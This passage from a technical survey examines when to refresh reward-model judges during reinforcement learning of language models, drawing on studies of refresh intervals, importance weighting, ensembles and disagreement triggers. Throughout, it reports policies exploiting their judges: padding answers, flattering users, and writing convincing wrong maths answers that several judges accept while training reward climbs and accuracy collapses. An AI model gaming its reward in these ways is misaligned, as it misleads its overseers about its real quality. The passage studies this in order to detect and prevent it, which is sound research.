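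In a second test, with a Qwen3-0.6B policy, the two corrections together raised the average score on five sets of maths problems from 15.4% to 16.7%. Without them, the policy still beat the 11.6% it scored before reinforcement learning, so unbalanced updates don't ruin every run. This evidence comes from a single seed, and the researchers show the collapse only as a curve. Still, it shows that labels can be accurate, recent and independent of the judge and still produce a bad refresh.

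In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) updated their judge at every training step and avoided the imbalance by design. The judge reads a maths problem, a reference answer and the policy's answer. For each problem, the researchers looked for one policy answer that a rule-based checker accepted. They then had a language model rewrite it to reach a wrong result, and used the checker to confirm the error. They trained the judge to score the original above the altered copy.

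The method depends on the checker's approvals being reliable. In a preliminary test, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were correct, so its approvals are good training labels. It missed 204 other correct answers, often because of their format, but the judge can learn from the approvals and still give credit to correct answers in unfamiliar formats.

The Qwen policy's accuracy fell 16 points below its starting level when the judge was frozen. On one benchmark, accuracy collapsed around step 120 while the training reward climbed towards the maximum. When the judge was updated at every step, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy improved.

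In *Cooper*, the judge's score was the policy's main reward. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave the judge a smaller role and trained policies on multi-step tasks in text-based household games and on a computer desktop. The reward for each step was the verified result of the whole task (+1 for success, −1 for failure) plus the average of three verdicts from the judge, each also +1 or −1. The table compares average accuracy with frozen and updated judges in the two studies.

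| Policy and task | Before training | Frozen judge | Updated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 54.9% | 38.9% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, maths | 38.5% | 24.8% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, household games | 39.0% | 51.1% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, computer use | 40.4% | 48.3% | 49.6% |

Updating the judge helped in every row, most of all where the policy depended most on the judge. In the last two rows, the verified result limited how much a policy could gain from the judge's errors, and the frozen judge did no obvious harm.

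The updates rescued a failing judge, but the maths policies did almost as well without one. Training them directly on the rule-based checker that supplied the labels gave 57.5% for Qwen and 42.2% for Llama, only about half a point below training with the updated judge.

*RLAnything* is closer to the toy model because its judge learns partly from its own verdicts. The combined reward for a step is a weighted sum of the task outcome and the average of the judge's verdicts. Positive verdicts receive this reward, and negative verdicts receive its opposite. Suppose a task fails, which counts as −1, but two of the judge's three verdicts on a step are positive, for an average of 1/3. If the outcome and the verdicts have equal weight, the combined reward is −1 + 1/3 = −2/3, and the judge learns to be more negative. If the verdicts count four times as much, the reward is −1 + 4/3 = +1/3, and the judge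 learns to repeat its majority opinion even though the task failed.

Wang, Xie and colleagues tried these weights in the household games. When they raised the weight on the judge's own verdicts from 1 to 4, its accuracy at predicting verified results fell from 62.4% to 60.2%. Its accuracy on individual steps rose from 55.5% to 57.4%, but the reference labels for steps came from a stronger language model, not people. The toy model would predict the fall, but not the rise unless the judge and the stronger model share some errors. The judge's agreement with itself may also contain useful information that the task result does not, since a failed task can include many sensible steps. The policy did slightly better at the lower weight, 54.1% against 53.3%.

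### Continual updates on fresh preferences

Most writing and advice has no answer key, so a refresh needs new preference labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using such labels with a 9-billion-parameter policy. A much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, simulated the human choices. Every label came from outside the loop, which corresponds to h = 1 in the toy model.

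One method collected all its comparisons on the initial policy's answers and trained the judge once. A second retrained the judge every 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons, each time pooling all the data so far and restarting both judge and policy from their initial weights. A third updated the existing judge and policy after every batch of 64 comparisons. Over 200,000 comparisons, the second method would retrain the judge about eight times, while the third would make more than 3,000 small updates.

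The periodic and continual methods both did much better than training the judge once. A version of continual updating that also chose the most informative pairs to label did best. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the result of training once on 200,000. Part of that tenfold saving comes from the choice of pairs, not just from more frequent updates. Asghari and colleagues say that periodic retraining helps more as the period gets shorter, but they report results for only one period.

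Fresh labels alone did not make continual training stable. Earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. The researchers fixed this by changing the policy's update rule rather than the judge. For each pair of answers, the rule uses the judge's estimate of the probability that an answer would win, minus one half. An answer with a 70% chance gets +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. The change adds a small positive constant to both. If the constant were 0.05, they would get +0.25 and −0.15, so training would encourage the better answer more strongly than it discouraged the worse one. This eliminated the decline without lowering the learning rate, which had reduced performance.

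These results appear to conflict with those of Wolf and colleagues, who found that continuing from the latest policy was the worst option. The most likely explanation is that their policy moved further between refreshes. It trained for 6,000 steps against each judge and had already overoptimised by the next refresh, whereas the policy in continual training had little time to exploit any version of the judge. The continually trained policy was also more than 20 times larger, and its update rule held it close to a moving average of its own recent weights, which may also have contributed.

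The evidence for continual updating is also narrower than the size of the gains suggests, because the same simulator supplied the labels and decided which policy won in the final evaluation. The win rate would drop if the judge and policy drifted away from the simulator's preferences, but they could follow the simulator away from human preferences without lowering it.

### Checks before a new judge takes over

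In all of these experiments, each new judge automatically replaced the old one. A developer could instead keep the old judge until the new one passes some tests. No study here measures how much such tests would help, but the failures above suggest what they should cover.

A regression test checks that a refresh has not brought back an old fault. Whenever someone discovers an exploit, the developer saves examples of it with human verdicts. For the length-biased judge, these might be pairs of a padded answer and a concise one that is at least as good. Every later judge must match the human verdicts on these examples, which are kept out of its training data. A rubric judge can also keep some of its criteria fixed from one refresh to the next.

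Both judges score the same examples, so it is useful to compare them on the ones where they differ. Suppose that on 200 saved pairs the new judge corrects 4 of the old judge's errors and makes 12 new ones. If the two judges were equally good, each of these 16 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either judge, and a split at least this bad for the new judge would occur about 4% of the time. That is a good reason to investigate, although overall accuracy has dropped by only 4 points.

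Like the fixed test set in the reasoning-judge experiments, saved examples can miss exploits that appear only in the policy's new answers. In *Cooper*, the judge scored 89.4% on a fixed benchmark before policy training began, yet the policy exploited it badly when it was kept frozen. When the judge was updated during training, its score stayed at about 89.7% throughout a successful run. A fixed benchmark is therefore mainly useful for detecting forgetting in the judge.

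The developer therefore also needs a fresh sample of the policy's answers, labeled by a source that did not help train the judge. Otherwise a judge that has drifted with the policy will pass easily. Accuracy should be reported separately for correct and incorrect answers, which would expose the kind of collapse that unbalanced updates can cause. If three-quarters of the sample is correct, for example, a judge that approves everything scores 75% overall but misjudges every incorrect answer.

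A developer who replaces the judge with a different model needs to run the full set of tests again, even if the new model ranks higher on public benchmarks. The same applies when a provider updates a judge that the developer uses over the internet. A new model may have faults that none of the saved examples cover, so it helps to score the same recent answers with both judges and have people read the cases where they disagree most.

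A refresh can also change the scale of the scores. If the new judge ranks every answer in the same order but spreads its scores twice as widely, the KL penalty becomes half as strong relative to the reward. In the earlier example of the length-biased judge, this would have the same effect as halving β from 0.1 to 0.05. A developer can prevent this by rescaling the new scores to the old mean and spread on a shared set of answers. Any threshold based on the old scores also needs checking, as does PPO's value function, which has learned to predict the old judge's rewards.

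A judge can pass all these tests and still fail once the policy starts training against it. The developer should therefore save the policy and the old judge before the switch, run a short trial of training, and have people compare answers from before and after. If the answers have become worse, going back to the saved policy is safer than refreshing the judge again and continuing to train, because the overoptimised policies in the four-round experiment did not recover under a better judge.

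## Refreshing at fixed intervals

Developers refreshed judges at fixed intervals for several years before anyone measured how much the length of the interval mattered. A fixed schedule is easy to run, but choosing the interval means weighing the resources each refresh takes against the harm from a judge that is becoming outdated.

### Weekly labels at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example from Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked to the best current policies and chose between pairs of answers. The developers mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained new judges on the mixture, and trained new policies against those judges. The crowdworkers then talked to the new policies. Both the judges and the policies changed weekly.

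Meta took a similar approach with its Llama 2 chat models. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, report that raters delivered comparisons in weekly batches, over a million in all. Only the labelling was weekly; the policy went through five successive versions. Before tuning each new version, the developers collected comparisons of answers from the latest existing one, because a judge's accuracy can drop quickly when it has not been trained on the policy's new kinds of answer.

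Neither team compared a week with any other interval. A week is convenient for organising paid raters, and the choice may have had little to do with how fast the judges were going stale. The amount a policy changes can also vary widely from one week to the next.

### The simplest interval rule

A small model makes the trade-off explicit. Its numbers are illustrations, not measurements. Suppose each refresh costs C, which covers labels, compute and any disruption to training. A new judge does no harm at first, but the harm per training step grows by a with every step since the last refresh, so after t steps it is at. Over an interval of T steps, the harm adds up to aT²/2. Adding the cost of one refresh and dividing by T gives the average cost per step:

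C/T + aT/2.

Longer intervals spread the cost of a refresh over more steps but let the harm build up. The derivative is −C/T² + a/2, which is zero when

T = √(2C/a).

With C = 200 and a = 0.01, the best interval is 200 steps, where each of the two terms is 1 and their sum is 2. The sum rises to 2.5 if the judge is refreshed every 100 steps (2 + 0.5) or every 400 steps (0.5 + 2).

So an interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the combined refresh expense and quality loss by only 25%. Because of the square root, misjudging C or a by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by only a factor of two. Expressing C and a in the same unit is harder, since C is mostly money and a is a loss of quality in the policy.

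The rule understates the effect of choosing the wrong interval if harm accelerates. Suppose the harm per step grows with the square of the time since the last refresh, at a rate that keeps 200 steps as the best interval. The average cost is then 1.5 at 200 steps, about 2.1 at 100 steps and 2.5 at 400 steps. Halving the interval raises the average cost by 42% and doubling it raises it by 67%, so a developer who is unsure should choose the shorter interval.

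The rule also fails when a refresh can't undo the harm. The formula assumes that each refresh resets the harm to zero, but in the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, policies that had badly overoptimised did not recover under a new judge. Suppose a policy suffers lasting damage if it trains against one judge for more than 450 steps. If a refresh cost 1,800, the formula would give an interval of 600 steps, so the developer would have to impose the 450-step limit separately.

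Disruption from switching judges lengthens the best interval. If poor training after a switch adds 600 to the 200 for labels and compute, C rises to 800 and the best interval doubles to 400 steps. This disruption may explain the result of the most direct test of refresh intervals so far.

### Retraining the judge on old labels

Ackermann and colleagues refreshed their judge without collecting new labels. They start from a statistical argument that a reward model fitted to old answers is wrong for the current policy, no matter how many old answers are used.

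An estimate is consistent if it approaches the right value as the data grow without limit. Even with unlimited pairs from the starting policy, training finds the judge that best fits those pairs. But training now requires the judge that best fits the current policy's answers, which is generally a different one. The two would be the same if a reward model could reproduce human preferences exactly. In practice it can't, and training makes it most accurate on the kinds of answer that are common in the data.

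Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, but a judge can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. A judge fitted to answers of 150 to 350 words learns a bonus for length, because most of that range is below 300, while one fitted to answers of 500 to 700 words learns a penalty. A million more comparisons between short answers would only make the estimate of the bonus more precise.

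The obvious remedy is to label new answers. Ackermann and colleagues instead used importance weighting, which gives each old pair more or less influence according to how likely the current policy is to write it. For a pair of answers A and B to the same prompt, the weight is

w = [π_now(A) × π_now(B)] / [π_start(A) × π_start(B)],

where π(A) is the probability that a policy writes A. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write A and twice as likely to write B, the pair counts six times. If it is half as likely to write each of them, the pair counts a quarter. The old label remains valid because a person's choice between A and B does not depend on which policy wrote them.

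With enough data, the weighted loss on the old pairs matches the loss the judge would have on pairs from the current policy, but getting enough data can be a problem. The researchers prove a bound on the judge's error that is proportional to the largest weight. If that weight doubles, it takes roughly four times as many pairs to compensate. If the starting policy almost never wrote 700-word answers, there will be hardly any such pairs to give more weight to.

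The first test of the method was a toy task in which a policy picks a point on a plane and the judge is a tiny neural network. Retraining with full weights every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary training stalled.

For language models, they weakened the weights drastically to keep them from varying too much. They made the ratio's denominator a blend of 90% starting policy and 10% current policy, which caps the ratio at 10, and then raised the ratio to the power 0.001. No pair can therefore count more than about 1.002 times (10^0.001) its normal amount, and a pair that has become a billion times less likely still keeps about 98% of its weight. As a result, the retrained judge learned from almost the same weighting of the data as the first one.

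The main experiment trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. A gold judge with 8 billion parameters labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries. After every 100,000 training samples, the researchers made three changes:

1. They retrained the judge on the same pairs with new weights.
2. They measured the KL penalty from the latest policy, not from the original one.
3. They reset PPO's optimiser and its value function, which predicts the reward a policy should expect on each prompt.

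Averaged over three seeds, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after 300,000 samples, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. On a chatbot task, with one seed per model, the gains were only about three points.

Much of the improvement may have been unrelated to the judge. The researchers used a single-seed run on the summarisation task to separate the effects of the changes.

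| Version in the study by Ackermann and colleagues | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| Optimiser and value function reset, same judge | 60.0% |
| KL reference moved, same judge | 67.5% |
| All changes, with a retrained judge | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. The remaining four points are not much larger than the standard deviation between seeds for ordinary PPO in the main experiment, which was 2.7 points. Since the weights changed so little, some of the remainder could also come from the second judge making different random errors from the first, so that the policy could no longer exploit the old ones.

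In another single-seed run, a fourth round raised the win rate from 71.7% to 74.4%, and a fifth raised it only to 74.9%. Wolf and colleagues used new labels, and their gains leveled off after about three rounds.

### Why longer intervals did better

Ackermann and colleagues varied the refresh interval between 10,000 and 100,000 samples. Longer intervals led to higher gold scores both by the end of training and at the same KL divergence, so the improvement didn't come only from the policy moving further.

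The researchers suspect that the value function causes the problem. PPO subtracts the value function's prediction from the reward to judge whether an answer was better or worse than expected. After a switch to a new judge, the value function starts from scratch, and its predictions are poor until it has trained on enough new rewards. If it predicts a reward of 1 on a prompt where the policy usually earns 3, an answer that scores 2 counts as better than expected, and PPO makes that answer more likely even though it is below average.

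In runs with the longest interval, the value function's error stayed high for roughly the first 20,000 samples after a switch. The table shows what each interval implies for a run of 300,000 samples, based on that figure and the 52 minutes that one retraining took on eight GPUs.

| Refresh interval (samples) | Share of the interval after the first 20,000 samples | Retrainings | Retraining time |
|---|---|---|---|
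| 10,000 | 0% | 29 | 1,508 minutes |
| 25,000 | 20% | 11 | 572 minutes |
| 50,000 | 60% | 5 | 260 minutes |
| 100,000 | 80% | 2 | 104 minutes |

Policy training took 507 minutes. At the longest interval, the two retrainings added 19% to the run's total time. At the shortest interval, retraining would take about three times as long as policy training, and the value function would never settle before the next switch.

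This explanation fits the result but is still a hypothesis. Each refresh also moved the KL reference and reset the optimiser, so a shorter interval changed several things at once. The researchers could separate these effects with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and needs no value function. They used GRPO for their largest policy (6.9 billion parameters), but varied the interval only with PPO, on a 1-billion-parameter policy and with one seed.

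Early in training, however, the runs with shorter intervals did better, so a developer who can run only a few policy updates might prefer to refresh the judge more often.

Because every refresh reused the same labels, the test doesn't show how often to collect fresh ones. A new judge trained on the policy's latest mistakes is more useful, and may justify more disruption. Asghari and colleagues got good results with far more frequent updates, but they had fresh labels and only adjusted an existing judge. Their update rule also scored each answer against another answer, which may have left less to relearn after each change. A developer who uses PPO and fully retrains the judge should keep the interval several times longer than the value function takes to settle, or train the value function on the new judge's scores before the policy learns from them.

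### A refresh that gained nothing and one that helped

A refresh is wasted if the policy has barely changed. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained language models to predict their own behaviour, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. They created the training labels by running the starting model with and without the edit and recording what it did. Training then changed the model, so its behaviour might no longer match those labels. This raises the same question about when to refresh, although no judge is involved.

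The researchers first tested this in supervised training, where the model learns to copy correct predictions. They relabelled 100 or 1,000 examples every 30 to 125 steps and measured accuracy with ROC AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. In the format they adopted, the model scored 0.731 without refreshing and between 0.718 and 0.725 with it. Refreshing added 25–60% to the running time. The model's answers had changed too little over about 250 steps for the new labels to differ much from the old, partly because the researchers trained only a small set of added weights (an adapter) and left the original model unchanged.

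In reinforcement learning, where the labels determined the reward, the results were worse. The run without a refresh reached 0.700, while the six refreshed runs reached between 0.506 and 0.665. The runs that relabelled 500 examples at a time did worse than those that relabelled 100. But on a broader set of self-prediction tasks, one refreshed run scored almost the same as an unrefreshed one, so the harm may be specific to the task the models trained on. In the interval formula, a is close to zero here, and the best interval is longer than the run.

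Refreshing did help in one robotics study. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to estimate, from a robot's recent camera images, the probability that the robot would complete its task. The model learned from successful and failed attempts, without human labels for the moments in between. At the last moment of an attempt, the training target was the actual result (1 for success, 0 for failure). At every earlier moment, it was an estimate of success made with the next image included, so information about the result spread backwards through the attempt.

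The reward at each moment was the estimated probability of success minus one, so a robot with a 90% chance of success lost 0.1 and one with a 30% chance lost 0.7. Without the subtraction, a robot could collect more reward just by taking longer, much as a length-biased judge rewards padding.

In each round, the robots made new attempts, the researchers updated the reward model on them, and the policy then trained on the updated rewards. Wu and colleagues compared this with training on a fixed reward model, using the same amount of data and policy training. Training with the refreshed model improved overall success rates by 20–26% over the starting policies and by 8–12% over training with the fixed model. In unfamiliar conditions, its advantage over the fixed model was 15–20%.

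That larger advantage would be expected if the fixed model had become less accurate on new behaviour. The labels came from the physical result of each attempt, which the reward model could not distort. A writing judge rarely has such a reliable source of labels. Wu and colleagues' result favours refreshing over not refreshing, but it does not show how often to refresh because they did not vary the interval.

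### Intervals that lengthen over time

A fixed schedule can change its interval during a run. The best theoretical evidence on this comes from Q-learning, an older form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action in each situation.

Q-learning moves each value estimate towards a target, which is the immediate reward plus γ times the highest estimated value in the next situation. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. Because the targets depend on the estimates, they move whenever the estimates do, which can make learning unstable. A common solution is to calculate the targets from a frozen copy of the estimates and replace the copy every K steps. When the estimates come from a neural network, this copy is called the target network. Wu and colleagues used a similar slowly changing copy to train their reward model.

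Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* that a constant K is suboptimal in the tabular case, where the program stores a separate value for every situation and action. They call K the target update frequency, but it counts the steps between copies, so their recommendation to increase the frequency means that the intervals should get longer.

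The reason is a simple inequality. Let E be the largest error in the estimates when the program makes a new copy. By the next copy, the expected error is at most

γE + η,

where η is the error from learning the targets with a limited number of samples. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5, an error of 10 falls to 9.5 or less. But an error of 1 could rise to 1.4. If η stays at 0.5, the bound settles at η/(1 − γ) = 5 after many copies, whether the error started above or below that level. Early on, rough learning between copies is good enough. Later, η has to shrink, which takes more samples per copy and therefore longer intervals.

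In their analysis, the intervals should grow in proportion to γ^(−2n/3), where n is the number of copies so far. With γ = 0.9, each interval is about 7% longer than the last, and the length doubles after about ten copies. This removes a logarithmic factor from the number of samples needed to guarantee a target error. With the same γ, that factor is about 4.6 for a target error of 0.1 and 6.9 for 0.01, so the theoretical reduction is modest. In two small experiments, a grid world and a simulated lunar landing, lengthening the intervals made training noticeably more stable, especially when the first interval was short.

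Even in Q-learning, a longer interval is not always safer. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) studies a version that calculates values from a weighted sum of features. Under certain conditions on the features and the step size, every sufficiently long interval leads to the correct solution of the equation the method is meant to solve. But stability at an interval of one step and at very long intervals does not guarantee stability at the intervals in between.

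These proofs may not carry over to judges, because the frozen copy and the judge play different roles. The learner can replace the copy with no extra work and no outside input, whereas a judge that copied the policy's opinions would be the extreme case of co-drift. In tabular Q-learning, each replacement also shrinks the existing error by a known factor, and no such guarantee exists for judges. Most importantly, a longer interval lets Q-learning match its frozen targets more accurately, as the proof requires, but a policy that matches a frozen judge more accurately may just be exploiting it more thoroughly.

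Developers might also lengthen the intervals during a run, because later judges in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues held up better than earlier ones as the policy moved away from its starting point. If each refresh halved *a* and left *C* unchanged, the interval formula would give 200 steps, then 283, 400 and 566. However, a more capable policy might find exploits faster, which would raise *a* and call for shorter intervals. Wolf and colleagues and Ackermann and colleagues kept the interval constant within each run, so their results don't show which effect is stronger. A cautious developer could lengthen the interval only after finding little to correct in several refreshes.

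### What a clock offers

A fixed schedule makes the labelling workload predictable. Suppose each weekly refresh uses 1,500 human comparisons that take three minutes each. That is 75 hours of work a week, or about two full-time raters, whom the developer can hire and train before the run starts. If refreshes came irregularly, three might fall in one week, requiring 225 hours of rating, and none in the following month. The developer would then have to pay raters to wait, accept delays or rush the labelling. Regular batches also make it easier to notice when the raters' standards are changing.

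The policy can't influence when a scheduled refresh happens. This matters even if the policy isn't trying to avoid one. Suppose a developer refreshes the judge only when average answer length grows by half. A policy that pads its answers will trigger a refresh, and the new judge may stop rewarding padding. A policy that flatters users without writing longer answers won't trigger one, so the flattery will keep earning reward. Over time, the exploits that remain are the ones the rule doesn't detect. A fixed schedule refreshes the judge in both cases, although the refresh will correct the flattery only if the new labels reveal it.

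A schedule set in advance also gives the developer less influence over the timing. Without one, a developer who sees scores rising steadily may be tempted to postpone an expensive refresh, even though the rise may be the result of overoptimisation.

A fixed schedule is simpler than one triggered by a detector, and it doesn't necessarily perform worse. In *A-RSI* (2026), a periodic schedule finished 0.30 points ahead of a detector-driven one, though each refresh replaced the model's training tasks rather than a judge. But if a judge fails early in an interval, a fixed schedule won't refresh it until the interval ends.

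## Refreshing when the judge disagrees with the policy or with other judges

A developer might catch a failing judge before the next scheduled refresh by comparing its verdicts with another model's. Measuring disagreement requires no human labels, so the developer could do it at every training step. The usefulness of this check depends on which model the judge is compared with.

### Measuring disagreement

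The policy ranks answers implicitly through the probabilities it gives them. Let π(A) be the probability that the policy writes answer A, and π_ref(A) the probability that the reference model does. The log-ratio

s(A) = log π(A) − log π_ref(A)

is positive if training has made A more likely. The policy ranks A above B if s(A) is larger than s(B), and the disagreement rate is the share of pairs that the judge ranks the other way round. Raw probabilities would be a poor substitute, because every extra token lowers an answer's probability and short answers would nearly always win. A developer can also prompt the policy to say which answer is better.

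An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answers. Its disagreement can be measured as either the spread of scores for one answer or the share of answer pairs on which members pick different winners. The spread is meaningful only if the scores are on a common scale, since each reward model has an arbitrary zero point. A developer can also compare the judge with a different kind of scorer, such as another language model or a program that checks final answers, and count how many times the two reach opposite verdicts.

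### Why a trained policy agrees with its judge

The policy is a poor source of second opinions because training teaches it to rank answers as the judge does. This follows from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, also take as their starting point:

π(A) = π_ref(A) × e^(r(A)/β) / Z.

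Here r(A) is the judge's score and Z is the rescaling factor for the prompt. Taking logarithms gives βs(A) = r(A) − β log Z. Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

β(s(A) − s(B)) = r(A) − r(B).

The optimal policy therefore ranks every pair as the judge does, and by the same margin, even when the judge is wrong. With the length-biased judge and β at 0.1, the longer answer's log-ratio ends up 2 higher, and 0.1 × 2 equals the judge's 0.2 bias.

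Real runs end before reaching this optimum, so some disagreement remains, but it largely reflects how much of the judge's ranking the policy has not yet learned. The table shows 100 invented pairs early in training and in two possible later situations.

| Stage | Both right | Only judge right | Only policy right | Both wrong | Disagreement | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 35% | 70% |
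| Late, judge still sound | 68 | 2 | 1 | 29 | 3% | 70% |
| Late, judge stale | 54 | 1 | 2 | 43 | 3% | 55% |

A trigger set at 20% would fire early, when the judge had not decayed, and would not fire later even if it had. It might also fire straight after a refresh, because the policy would still rank answers as the old judge did. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), by contrast, the judge's agreement with outside experts fell during policy training and rose sharply after each update to the judge.

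No published system seems to refresh a judge on judge-policy disagreement alone. *It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) comes closest with a measure called SEAM. For each prompt, SEAM compares a good answer with several answers known to be worse, such as ones that GPT-4 wrote badly on request. If the judge scores a worse answer above the good one, SEAM multiplies the size of that error by the policy's probability of writing the worse answer, adjusted for length, and then adds up the results.

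Suppose the judge overrates a padded answer by 0.2. If its adjusted probability under the policy rises from 0.01 to 0.3, its contribution rises from 0.002 to 0.06. A measure like this grows as the policy moves towards a known fault, so it could trigger a refresh, but it can't detect a fault that none of the prepared answers contain. Lu and colleagues used SEAM to filter training prompts, which improved results by 4.5%, and to choose prompts for extra training data, but not to time refreshes.

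### Disagreement within an ensemble

Reward models trained on the same comparisons should give similar scores to answers like those in the data, but may differ more on unfamiliar ones. Rising disagreement could therefore indicate that the policy is producing answers unlike those the judge was trained on. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) applies the same idea to a single model, which predicts a range of plausible rewards for each answer. A wider range indicates more uncertainty, which tends to be higher for the new kinds of answer that appear during training. The method uses the width to stabilise policy training, but a developer could also refresh the judge when the average width grows.

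Any such trigger needs a baseline. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that even reward models with identical configurations vary widely in their scores for the same answer. A developer would therefore have to measure the spread just after a refresh and watch for an increase.

Small ensembles also give noisy estimates. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members, the variance estimated for a single answer has a typical relative error of 71%. A trigger can average over many answers, and averaging over 500 would reduce the error to about 3% if the errors were independent.

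It is less certain that the spread rises when it should. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models separately and found that their spread was about the same on ordinary chat as on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. This suggests that an ensemble can remain in agreement on answers unlike any in its training data. An independent test would be useful, because Sun and colleagues were promoting a rival method.

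Their own method gives each answer a normal distribution of possible rewards. An answer's uncertainty is the average overlap between its distribution and those of the most recent answers. If two distributions both have a standard deviation of 1, their overlap is 1 when the means are equal, 0.61 when the means differ by 2 and 0.14 when they differ by 4. Training subtracts a multiple of this uncertainty from the reward. The win rate of policies trained with an ordinary reward model peaked at around step 600, while policies trained with this method kept improving for longer.

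As a refresh trigger, this measure would miss some drift, because the recent answers change along with the policy. If the mean reward of every answer drifts from 0 to 4 and the standard deviations stay the same, each answer still overlaps with its neighbours as much as before. Comparing new answers with a fixed set from just after the last refresh would avoid this.

Most ensemble methods also use disagreement to lower the reward. Hahami and colleagues derive a penalty equal to the variance divided by 2β. With β at 0.1, an answer with a mean score of 1 and a variance of 0.04 receives a reward of 0.8. The policy then learns to avoid answers the ensemble members disagree on, and disagreement falls. The remaining errors are ones all the members make, so an ensemble used for the penalty becomes less useful for triggering a refresh.

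### What an independent scorer adds

A second scorer is useful to the extent that its mistakes differ from the judge's. If each wrongly accepts or rejects 20% of answers, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of answers. If the judge's error rate then doubles to 40% and the second scorer stays the same, disagreement rises to 44%. But if the second scorer also makes all of the judge's new mistakes, disagreement stays at 32%.

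Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, used this kind of disagreement to track a judge's errors during policy training. Their judge was a program that compares maths answers with an answer key. It sometimes rejects a correct answer because of its form, for example 0.028672 when the key has 448/15625. At every policy update, they estimated how often this happened:

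1. The program graded all the new answers.
2. A small language model called TinyV regraded a random 10% of the rejected ones.
3. The researchers multiplied the number that TinyV accepted by ten, to estimate how many correct answers the program had rejected in total.
4. They divided this estimate by itself plus the number of answers the program had accepted, which gave the false-negative rate.
5. They combined the new rate with the previous average, giving the new one a weight of 10%.

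Suppose the program accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and TinyV accepts 12 of the 60 rejected answers it regrades. An estimated 120 answers were then wrongly rejected, for a false-negative rate of 120/520, or 23%. Older estimates lose weight gradually in the average and never drop out, although Cai and colleagues describe it as a sliding window. After a sudden change in the true rate, the average moves halfway to the new rate in about seven updates and 90% of the way in 22. That would be a short detection delay in a run of hundreds of steps.

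Because some rejections were mistaken, the researchers used the estimate to reduce their influence on the policy, rather than to trigger a refresh. This raised average accuracy on six sets of maths problems by 1.4 to 2.4 points for all four policies they tested. Overruling the program whenever TinyV accepted an answer gave worse results for three of the four policies than training on the program's verdicts alone.

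Those failures may reflect the second scorer's mistakes. In a separate check on 500 problems, the program wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while a language-model verifier wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. If both graded the same answers, the language model was wrong in more than four-fifths of their disagreements, so a trigger based on that pair would mostly have measured the language model's errors.

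The method also assumes that every answer the program accepts is correct. This is reasonable for a strict program with an answer key, but a policy exploits a model judge by giving wrong answers that the judge accepts. Tracking those answers would require regrading a sample of the accepted answers as well.

### Wrong answers that several judges accept

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tests how well a second judge can detect wrong answers that the policy has learned to make convincing. Zhou trained Qwen3 policies on school maths problems using a judge with no answer key. In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, and the judge accepted or rejected each answer. Training then made accepted answers more likely than rejected answers to the same question.

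Zhou measured the damage with a hidden-anchor audit, which compares final answers with an answer key that is kept out of training and hidden from the judge. On 1,319 test questions, averaged over three seeds, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20, widening the gap to 0.74. The judge's scores were not inflated in a control run that rewarded matches with the answer key, so the cause was training on the judge's verdicts.

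The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy can be at most 1 minus that accuracy, because a judge can't accept more than 100% of answers. At an accuracy of 0.20 the limit is 0.80, and the measured gap came close to it. The limit bounds how much exploitation is possible but doesn't predict whether it will happen. Zhou had deliberately lowered accuracy by making the policy answer without written reasoning. When a policy of the same size reasoned first, its accuracy was 0.84, so the gap could be at most 0.16, and after training it was 0.09.

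Zhou then had other models grade the same answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each model accepted, for one of the three seeds.

| Judge in Zhou's experiment | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, same model as the policy | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% |

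The last row is a strict ensemble of judges from three model families that fails an answer if any judge rejects it. It still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, and the average over three seeds was 65%. Using this ensemble as the reward didn't help either. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge not used in training rose from 56% to 85%.

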